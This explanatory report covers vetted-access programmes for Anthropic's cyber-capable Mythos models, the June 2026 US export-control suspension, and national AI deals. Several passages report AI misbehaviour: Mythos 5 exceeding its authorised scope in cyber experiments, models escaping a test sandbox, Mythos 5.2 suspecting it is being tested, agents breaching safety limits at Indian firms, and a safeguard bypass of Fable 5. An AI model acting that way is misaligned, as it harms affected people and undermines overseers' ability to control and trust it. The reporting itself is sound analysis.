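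Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (a simulated attack to find ways into a system), the writing of exploits, and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When they block a request to Fable 5.2, a less capable model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were false alarms.

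The two versions behave alike for most other work, so a novelist or an accountant would gain nothing from Mythos. A hospital's engineers could use a public Claude model to find a faulty line in their appointment software, but they would need an exploit to prove that the flaw matters, and Fable's classifiers are likely to block that.

Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. They don't need the vetting that direct access requires, but they can't direct the model freely or use it for other tasks.

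### Getting into the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic originally ran two schemes. Glasswing supplied Mythos to organisations the company had picked, while the Cyber Verification Program let approved security workers use Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. The Cyber Verification Program started small, and AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, could name only three companies in its first group in May. Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each including Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

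**Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins, taking apart malicious software and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply for it on an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic asks applicants for a passport or similar document, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their work, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

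**Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations may apply. A testing firm must show evidence such as an accreditation, public credit for a flaw it has found, or certified staff together with a report from a recent job. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants also attest that they do background checks on staff and control the devices they use. Up to 75 people per organisation can have this access.

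**Specialized Access** is for attacking the most sensitive systems, with permission, to find their weak points. These systems include power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. An applicant must explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government". The limit is 25 users. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, since most operators only need to defend theirs. Existing Glasswing members moved to this tier without needing new approval for the models they already used.

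All three tiers still forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The biology safeguards also stay in place, so a bank's security team can't use its access to ask about biological viruses.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave reasons for rejecting an organisation. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's main business is defence against attacks, whether it can verify the applicant's identity, and whether a government could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because such firms might pass the capability on or repurpose it.

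Anthropic published a test of how its safeguards differ between access tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without safeguards as 67.6 per cent.

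In the refusal formula, the model's skill stayed the same and only the share of blocked requests changed. A Red Team member therefore gets practically everything the model can do on this kind of task, and the top tier matters only for targets and techniques that the test left out. Because all ten challenges were attacks, the results don't show how often the safeguards will interrupt the ordinary defensive work of a hospital with Defense Access. The help page warns members to expect some mistaken blocks.

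### How Anthropic watches its vetted users

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks. It has much more control over members of the verification programme, because the model normally runs where the company can monitor it. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos conversations. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default the programme requires people to review those flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

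Members may use their access on their own code and systems, but need separate approval for each service they sell. In an approved service, the member's staff use Claude and the customer receives a finished report. Without this rule, one admitted company could sell access to customers Anthropic had turned away.

Some large customers are exempt from data retention and may join without it. This exemption matters for the newest users, who work in GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate for government and other sensitive work. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available there for the first time on 30 November. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026) says approved GovCloud customers can use the model on material covered by ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. Customers still have to apply through the verification programme.

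Government teams in GovCloud reach Mythos through Amazon's Bedrock service. Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic's help page limits the programme there to organisations with a data-retention exemption. If the same rule applies in GovCloud, Anthropic may know less about how a government team uses Mythos than about how an independent researcher with a personal subscription does.

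Vetting users doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had exceeded its authorised scope in 9 of 43 cyber experiments, affecting real people and organisations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's later tests suggest improvement. The company gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

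### Biology, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations doing beneficial biomedical research. The reasoning is the same as for cybersecurity. Knowledge that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so Fable blocks most biology research and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has published much less about this programme's checks than about its cybersecurity checks.

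Axios reported that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations when Fable came out. OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa, the company restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April. TechCrunch noted in its headline that OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Escape, a security company, joined both developers' programmes within the same month and said they solve the same problem, which is that asking a model to prove a flaw is exploitable amounts to describing an attack.

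OpenAI divided a single model, its September flagship GPT-6 Astra, much as Anthropic had. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. It planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through another programme, Daybreak. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it limited initial access to the whole model, not just particular functions.

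| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | About 200 organisations with critical software | Mythos models | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Defensive work with fewer blocks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Anthropic |
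| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | The fewest cyber blocks | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Biomedical research organisations | Mythos for biology | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Advanced cyber work that the public version refuses | OpenAI |
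| Google: first release of Gemini 4 Argon | Selected early users | The model itself | Google |

### What the vetted users have found

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The organisations verified the flaws themselves, and no independent body audited the total, which comes from 33 reports averaging about 3,900 flaws each. The organisations also classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times larger because most partners are missing from the survey, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate would be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to respond.

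Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500 vulnerabilities. Organisations had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at just over 9,300, or about 7 per cent of the combined total of vulnerabilities, although one patch can repair several flaws and some partners may not have reported theirs.

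Other claims suggest that Mythos saves skilled labour. Booz Allen, a government contractor, says one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, a job that it estimates would have taken a larger team several months. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Both organisations were working closely with Anthropic.

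None of these totals shows how many flaws a public model would have missed, but two other results give some indication. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities its models could rediscover, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tried, which means at least one other model had found each of the rest. Mythos seems to be better than other models at finding flaws, but they could also have found much of what its users found if somebody had run them on the right code.

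### Reported offensive use by the NSA

Anthropic presents the verification programme as defensive. But according to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported on 4 June that the company was helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) deploy Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA collects foreign communications and is part of the Defense Department, which was then fighting Anthropic in court.

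An unnamed source told the Financial Times that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. This is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't establish that the NSA has used the model to break into a particular network. The report is consistent with Claude Gov's usage policy, which already permitted offensive cyber operations, and such work would not have breached either of Anthropic's two exclusions.

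If the report is right, the NSA's case is one of the clearest examples of a reserved capability so far, much like that of the imagined agency that wanted to break into a shipyard's computers. The NSA would also have an interest in leaving some vulnerabilities unfixed. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in a widely used router wants the manufacturer to fix it, but an agency that uses the same flaw to break into foreign networks may want it left alone.

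### The head start and those left out

The case for restricting Mythos is that defenders need a head start. They have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. If both get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker may well finish first. Anthropic's forecast in June implied that models of this class would become common between December 2026 and June 2027, which would end the head start.

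The early partners' work also benefits outsiders. For example, everyone who uses OpenBSD gets the fix for its 27-year-old flaw, including people outside Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with organisations that maintain widely shared software, but a weaker reason to exclude a regional bank that wrote its own payment system, because no partner will scan the bank's code.

So far defenders have used the head start better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. A joint report by three security bodies, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Withholding the model for longer would give partners more time to patch, but money and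 staff for the volunteers who maintain open-source software would also help. In August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for this purpose (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits pay for more use of the model, but maintainers with a large backlog of reports may have a greater need for staff.

Companies outside the project complained about how Anthropic chose its partners. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that even US agencies struggled to get and use it, because the White House had not given them clear direction. A security company with Mythos can win customers from one without it, so Anthropic's choices affected competition as well as safety.

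This complaint has been somewhat weaker since October. A lone researcher can now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in days, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. The complaint still applies to the top tier, where a foreign company that wants to test its own country's power grid must pass a review involving the US government. An applicant may also be at a disadvantage because of the laws of the country it works in, however carefully it behaves.

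India has had most of these problems. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and Nasscom, the country's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal). The June expansion included India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients. In November Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, said it had gained access to Mythos 5.2, and its chief executive wrote that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers". The company did not disclose its tier or what it had run, so outsiders can't tell what its customers are getting.

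CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, also received access to Mythos, but has run only small experiments on limited data. A senior official told The Indian Express that CERT-In was wary of exposing sensitive information about government and critical infrastructure to a model on servers the agency doesn't control. CERT-In had recently revealed that AI agents had broken their safety limits and gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data, which gave it particular reason for caution. The newspaper reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

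The Pentagon addressed a similar concern by having models copied onto its own classified networks. CERT-In instead has to decide for each system whether the flaws Mythos might find justify handing over the information required. It can't use Mythos to find flaws in the most important systems as long as it keeps them out of the experiments.

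## Can the US government decide who may use a commercial model?

For a little over two weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's best models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government can therefore decide who uses a commercial model, at least for a while. It is much less clear that the law allows this, because Lutnick relied on export controls, which his department had no record of applying to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

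### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that a foreign military could also use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology". In these rules, technology means information that somebody needs to develop, make or use another item, such as the instructions for casting a jet engine's turbine blade.

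BIS gives the more sensitive items a classification number and specifies which destinations require a licence. The requirement can also depend on the recipient and the purpose. A company might be able to sell a machine tool to a Japanese car maker without a licence but need one to sell the same tool to a missile factory. BIS can refuse a licence or grant one with conditions.

A company can also export something without sending it abroad. If a firm in Texas shows the casting instructions to an Indian engineer on its staff, the regulations treat this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Firms that handle controlled technology therefore have to know their employees' nationalities.

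Most licence requirements come from published rules, but BIS can also impose one on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has done this fairly regularly with sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters usually concern particular customers in China that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The government doesn't publish the letters, but a public rule often follows.

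### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried to bring frontier models under export control by regulating copies of their weights. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Most of the rule concerned chips, which it placed under a worldwide licensing system with terms that varied by country group. It also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models.

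The weights control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would have to run constantly for about four months to do that many.

BIS exempted open weights, however much computing power the developer had used, since a licence requirement can't keep published weights from an adversary.

The rule controlled copies of the weights, not use of the model. A developer would have needed a licence under 4E091 to give a Brazilian company a copy of a controlled model's weights, but nobody would have needed one for that company to send requests to the model in Virginia. By contrast, Lutnick restricted use itself in June 2026.

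Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. BIS took another eighteen months to replace it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the weights control was still in the regulations but was not enforced, and no rule required a licence to use a model over the internet.

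### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their models before release. It states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models.

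Ten days later Lutnick made a licence mandatory for two of them. In a letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required Anthropic to apply for permission before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination or any "foreign person". The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, so a French programmer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could not use the models without permission.

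Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the shutdown the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that its other models were unaffected. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, because an internet address suggests where a user is but does not show the user's citizenship.

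Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a sales platform or an automated agent might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without anyone noticing. American customers lost access for these reasons, even though the letter did not apply to them.

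Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a good enough bypass could give a member of the public some of the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had taken researchers' findings about the bypass to senior officials. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

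Skilled attackers often get past other models' safeguards too, so a bypass alone would not make Fable unusual. The importance of this bypass depends on how much of Mythos' ability it exposed and how reliably it worked, and neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement settles those questions.

The administration may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

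### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as exempting the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restriction on Fable 5 did not change.

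As a result, for four days a list of approved institutions could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable, which had more. This makes sense if officials trusted the institutions more than they trusted Fable's safeguards. An electricity company is identifiable and has much to lose if it misuses the model, whereas Fable's safeguards had to prevent misuse by anonymous subscribers. Anthropic may have suggested names for the list, but the administration had to approve them.

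Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. Lutnick confirmed the change on X and wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Bove summarises several commitments that Anthropic made at the same time. The company would give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could review them and look for weaknesses, and would assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is and an agreed way of responding to one.

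The common scale might have prevented some of the dispute, since officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this bypass was. Early review gives the government more influence, because officials who find a weakness before release can press for changes while the developer still hopes to launch on time. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry".

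### Did Lutnick have the power to do this?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS can do this only if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes.

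The Commerce Department has a reasonable argument on risk. Mayer Brown, a law firm that doubts much of the letter's reasoning, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding "a factual basis in public record". A week before it released Fable, Anthropic said it knew of no safeguards robust enough for such a release. Perhaps the best defence of the letter's worldwide scope is that a foreign intelligence service could sign up under a false name, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade.

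Even so, Mayer Brown and Just Security both call the letter's breadth unprecedented. The regulation refers to specific exports and particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, so a Portuguese dentist using Fable for translation needed a licence just as a Russian military hacker did.

The procedure is also in dispute. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). A slow process would be poorly suited to an emergency, because instructions for a bypass can spread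 online within hours. But the process is also meant to let other departments catch mistakes, such as an order intended to keep a product from foreign spies that also removes it from American hospitals.

Both provisions also require the model to be something that export law controls. The department had previously treated weights and source code as controllable, but not a model itself. To count as technology, the model would have to be information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. The definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

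Even if a model is subject to export controls, the Commerce Department still has to show that using it remotely is an export. When a student in Toronto queries a model running on a server in Oregon, the student receives an answer, but the model's weights never leave Oregon. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the law in such cases as unsettled.

BIS's past advice mostly contradicts Lutnick's position. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no source code or technology. Companies widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. BIS gave similar guidance on renting computing power, on the grounds that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government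 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The government could reply that BIS wrote these opinions about a different kind of product. An online spreadsheet returns a total, but a frontier model might return working attack code, which is software, or an explanation of how to build a controlled machine, which is technology. On this view, the model's answer is the export. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading, in which BIS was targeting the models' offensive output, not claiming control over AI models in general.

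That argument better supports requiring a licence for dangerous answers than for all answers. The dentist's translation, for example, contains nothing controlled. The government would also have to argue that nobody can sort the answers in advance if the safeguards are unreliable, so it had to stop them all until Anthropic repaired the safeguards. That may be a sensible emergency policy, but it is hard to find in the text of the regulations.

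The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, makes the government's position more awkward. It would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale says BIS campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. An agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has, so this isn't conclusive. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

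The executive order of 2 June matters less to the legal argument than it might seem, because its statement about mandatory licences means only that one section of the order creates no power to require them. The Commerce Department keeps its powers under other laws. Developers could still fairly complain that the administration promised cooperation and then used compulsion ten days later.

Just Security reports speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. It says the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a developer must do about it. The government's reviews of OpenAI's new model that month are some evidence against the theory, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

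### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its platform and had employees in Canada. Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model and that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

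Because of the letter, Legion lost a product it had paid for, even though it was an American company and the government had not accused it of anything. Anthropic may have preferred negotiating to suing because it needed Lutnick's permission to reopen the models and was already fighting the administration in two other courts.

The government restored access to Fable a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick could send another letter at any time. In mid-November, WilmerHale still found it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to fully regulate remote access.

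### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

BIS finally issued a replacement rule on chips in November 2026. It took effect on 19 November and formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the new rule stops companies from getting round existing restrictions this way.

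An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review estimates this limit at 758 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import in a year without a licence. BIS also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved companies.

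Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule applies when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. The rule also removes 4E091, the classification for model weights, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS rescinded.

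| Measure | What required a licence | Who was shut out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips, and copies of closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations | Depended on the country and company | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly cancelled in November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Any access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | All foreign persons, and in practice everyone | Relaxed on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |
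| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips for foreign data centres that serve restricted companies above a limit, and for certain countries | Mainly companies based in China, Macau and embargoed countries | In force |

The Trump administration's actions are hard to explain as a single policy. In June it claimed power over a foreigner's use of a model running in the United States. In November it removed the only export control written specifically for model weights, although a copy of the weights gives its holder far more than a subscription does. Other export rules, such as those on military-intelligence users, can still apply to weights.

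The November rule doesn't turn the June letter into a general requirement. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so the rule's text does not cover someone abroad who uses them. If the Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using the next Fable, it would probably have to send another letter or write another rule. WilmerHale notes that the November rule includes a new provision for is-informed letters.

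### What early access gives the agencies

The June order gives the government a more durable way to influence who gets a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cybersecurity ability. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

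The government's lead over the public can therefore last longer than the 30 days, because the order doesn't limit the trusted partners' head start. Suppose officials receive a model on 1 March and the partners receive it on 31 March. If the developer then spends two months watching how the partners use it, the public gets it at the end of May, three months after the government.

An earlier draft would have given the government longer. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

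The order doesn't specify whether agencies may only test a model during this period or may also use it in their operations. It calls for suitable conditions on use, confidentiality and intellectual property, which leaves the answer to the framework or to each agreement. This matters most for the NSA, which was reportedly preparing to use Mythos for offensive operations. If it uses such models that way, it has an operational reason to want early access, in addition to checking whether a model is dangerous.

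The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's first group of Mythos partners did not include these kinds of organisation.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" but describes the classified tests and the review period as substantial new procedures. The letter of 12 June made the framework harder to refuse, because a developer that declines to show officials a model now knows that the Commerce Department may restrict the model after release, when customers already depend on it.

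Before the framework existed, OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do. At the government's request, it limited the model's first release, on 26 June, to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", in the company's words, quoted by Mayer Brown. That description shows that officials knew who the partners were, but not that they chose them. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to wider availability within weeks. But Axios reported that the company also considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

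Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 5 August 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on safety measures it had not made public, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". There is an obvious reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to do well on it. But secrecy also makes it difficult to know whether the government treats all developers alike.

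OpenAI and Google have since limited the first releases of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A limited release doesn't prove that officials asked for one, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed. The clearest sign of continuing government involvement is that Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed applications for the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme since October.

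### The allies who were shut out

The June letter made no exception for allies. Citizens and security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand needed a licence, even though these countries share some of their most sensitive intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. The exemption of 26 June went to US institutions. Under the wording that Axios quotes, a foreign employee of a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but Britain's cybersecurity agency could not.

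Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who works on AI regulation, said in November that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from these partners. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports her argument that the United States relies on its allies and should build a common set of Western AI tools with them. The practical case is strong in cybersecurity because allied governments run much of the same software, so when Australian officials find and report a flaw, they can help protect American networks too.

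One reason for caution is that each additional government with access is another place where an adversary might steal that access or recruit an insider. David Wroe, who works on AI security at Good Ancestors, said Australia wants to be first in line but that he understands why American companies and officials are careful about who gets such powerful tools.

The accounts differ on how long the allies waited. Head Topics says the administration partly reversed the ban after "a couple of months", but Bove reported on 1 July that both models were already available again to their respective users. Bove's date is more reliable because he was writing at the time, while Head Topics is a rewritten news report. Some allied agencies may still have waited longer for Anthropic to approve them for Mythos.

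Wroe also suggested that the United States should build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, and Anthropic is considering Australia for a training data centre. Local data centres would not have preserved Australians' access in June, because Lutnick's letter applied to foreign persons wherever they were. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an Australian whether the computer was in Sydney or Oregon.

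## What do countries get when they sign a national deal with an AI developer?

A national AI deal gives a state dedicated computing capacity, service or support from an AI developer. Many governments want AI data centres at home and often get them through these deals. Local data centres would not have protected them from the US suspension of June 2026, which came at very short notice. Politicians and companies like to call these deals "sovereign AI", which suggests that the state will control the result, but whether it does depends on the terms.

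### What a deal may contain

Suppose a country's health ministry uses an American model to sort letters from patients, and the developer stops serving the country. If the ministry owns a local data centre, it can load a different model, such as one with published weights, and resume sorting once its engineers have tested it. If the developer or a cloud company owns the machines, their location alone gives the ministry no right to use them. Storing the data domestically lets the ministry keep the letters but doesn't replace the model that sorted them, and a discounted national subscription ends when the service does.

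Tuning a model to local language and law can increase what a ministry loses if the developer withdraws access. If the developer trains the model further on the local dialect, for example, the ministry loses that improvement along with the model unless it has the resulting weights. Early or reserved access gives the ministry a head start over other customers, but the developer can withdraw that too.

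A government can keep the same service running after the developer leaves only if it holds a copy of the model's weights. It also needs its own machines to run the copy, engineers who understand it, and a licence that remains valid. Even then, the copy becomes outdated because new versions still come from the developer. The government also has to persuade the developer to share weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. US export law has been a smaller obstacle since the Commerce Department dropped its specific control on weights in November 2026.

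*After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) argues that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services, as well as keeping data in the country. Giacomelli heads an AI company and so has an interest in the argument, but a health ministry that relies on AI could share the concern.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, its programme for national deals, in 2025 and aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the programme helps governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The programme's first deal shows the tension between sovereignty and coordination with the U.S. government.

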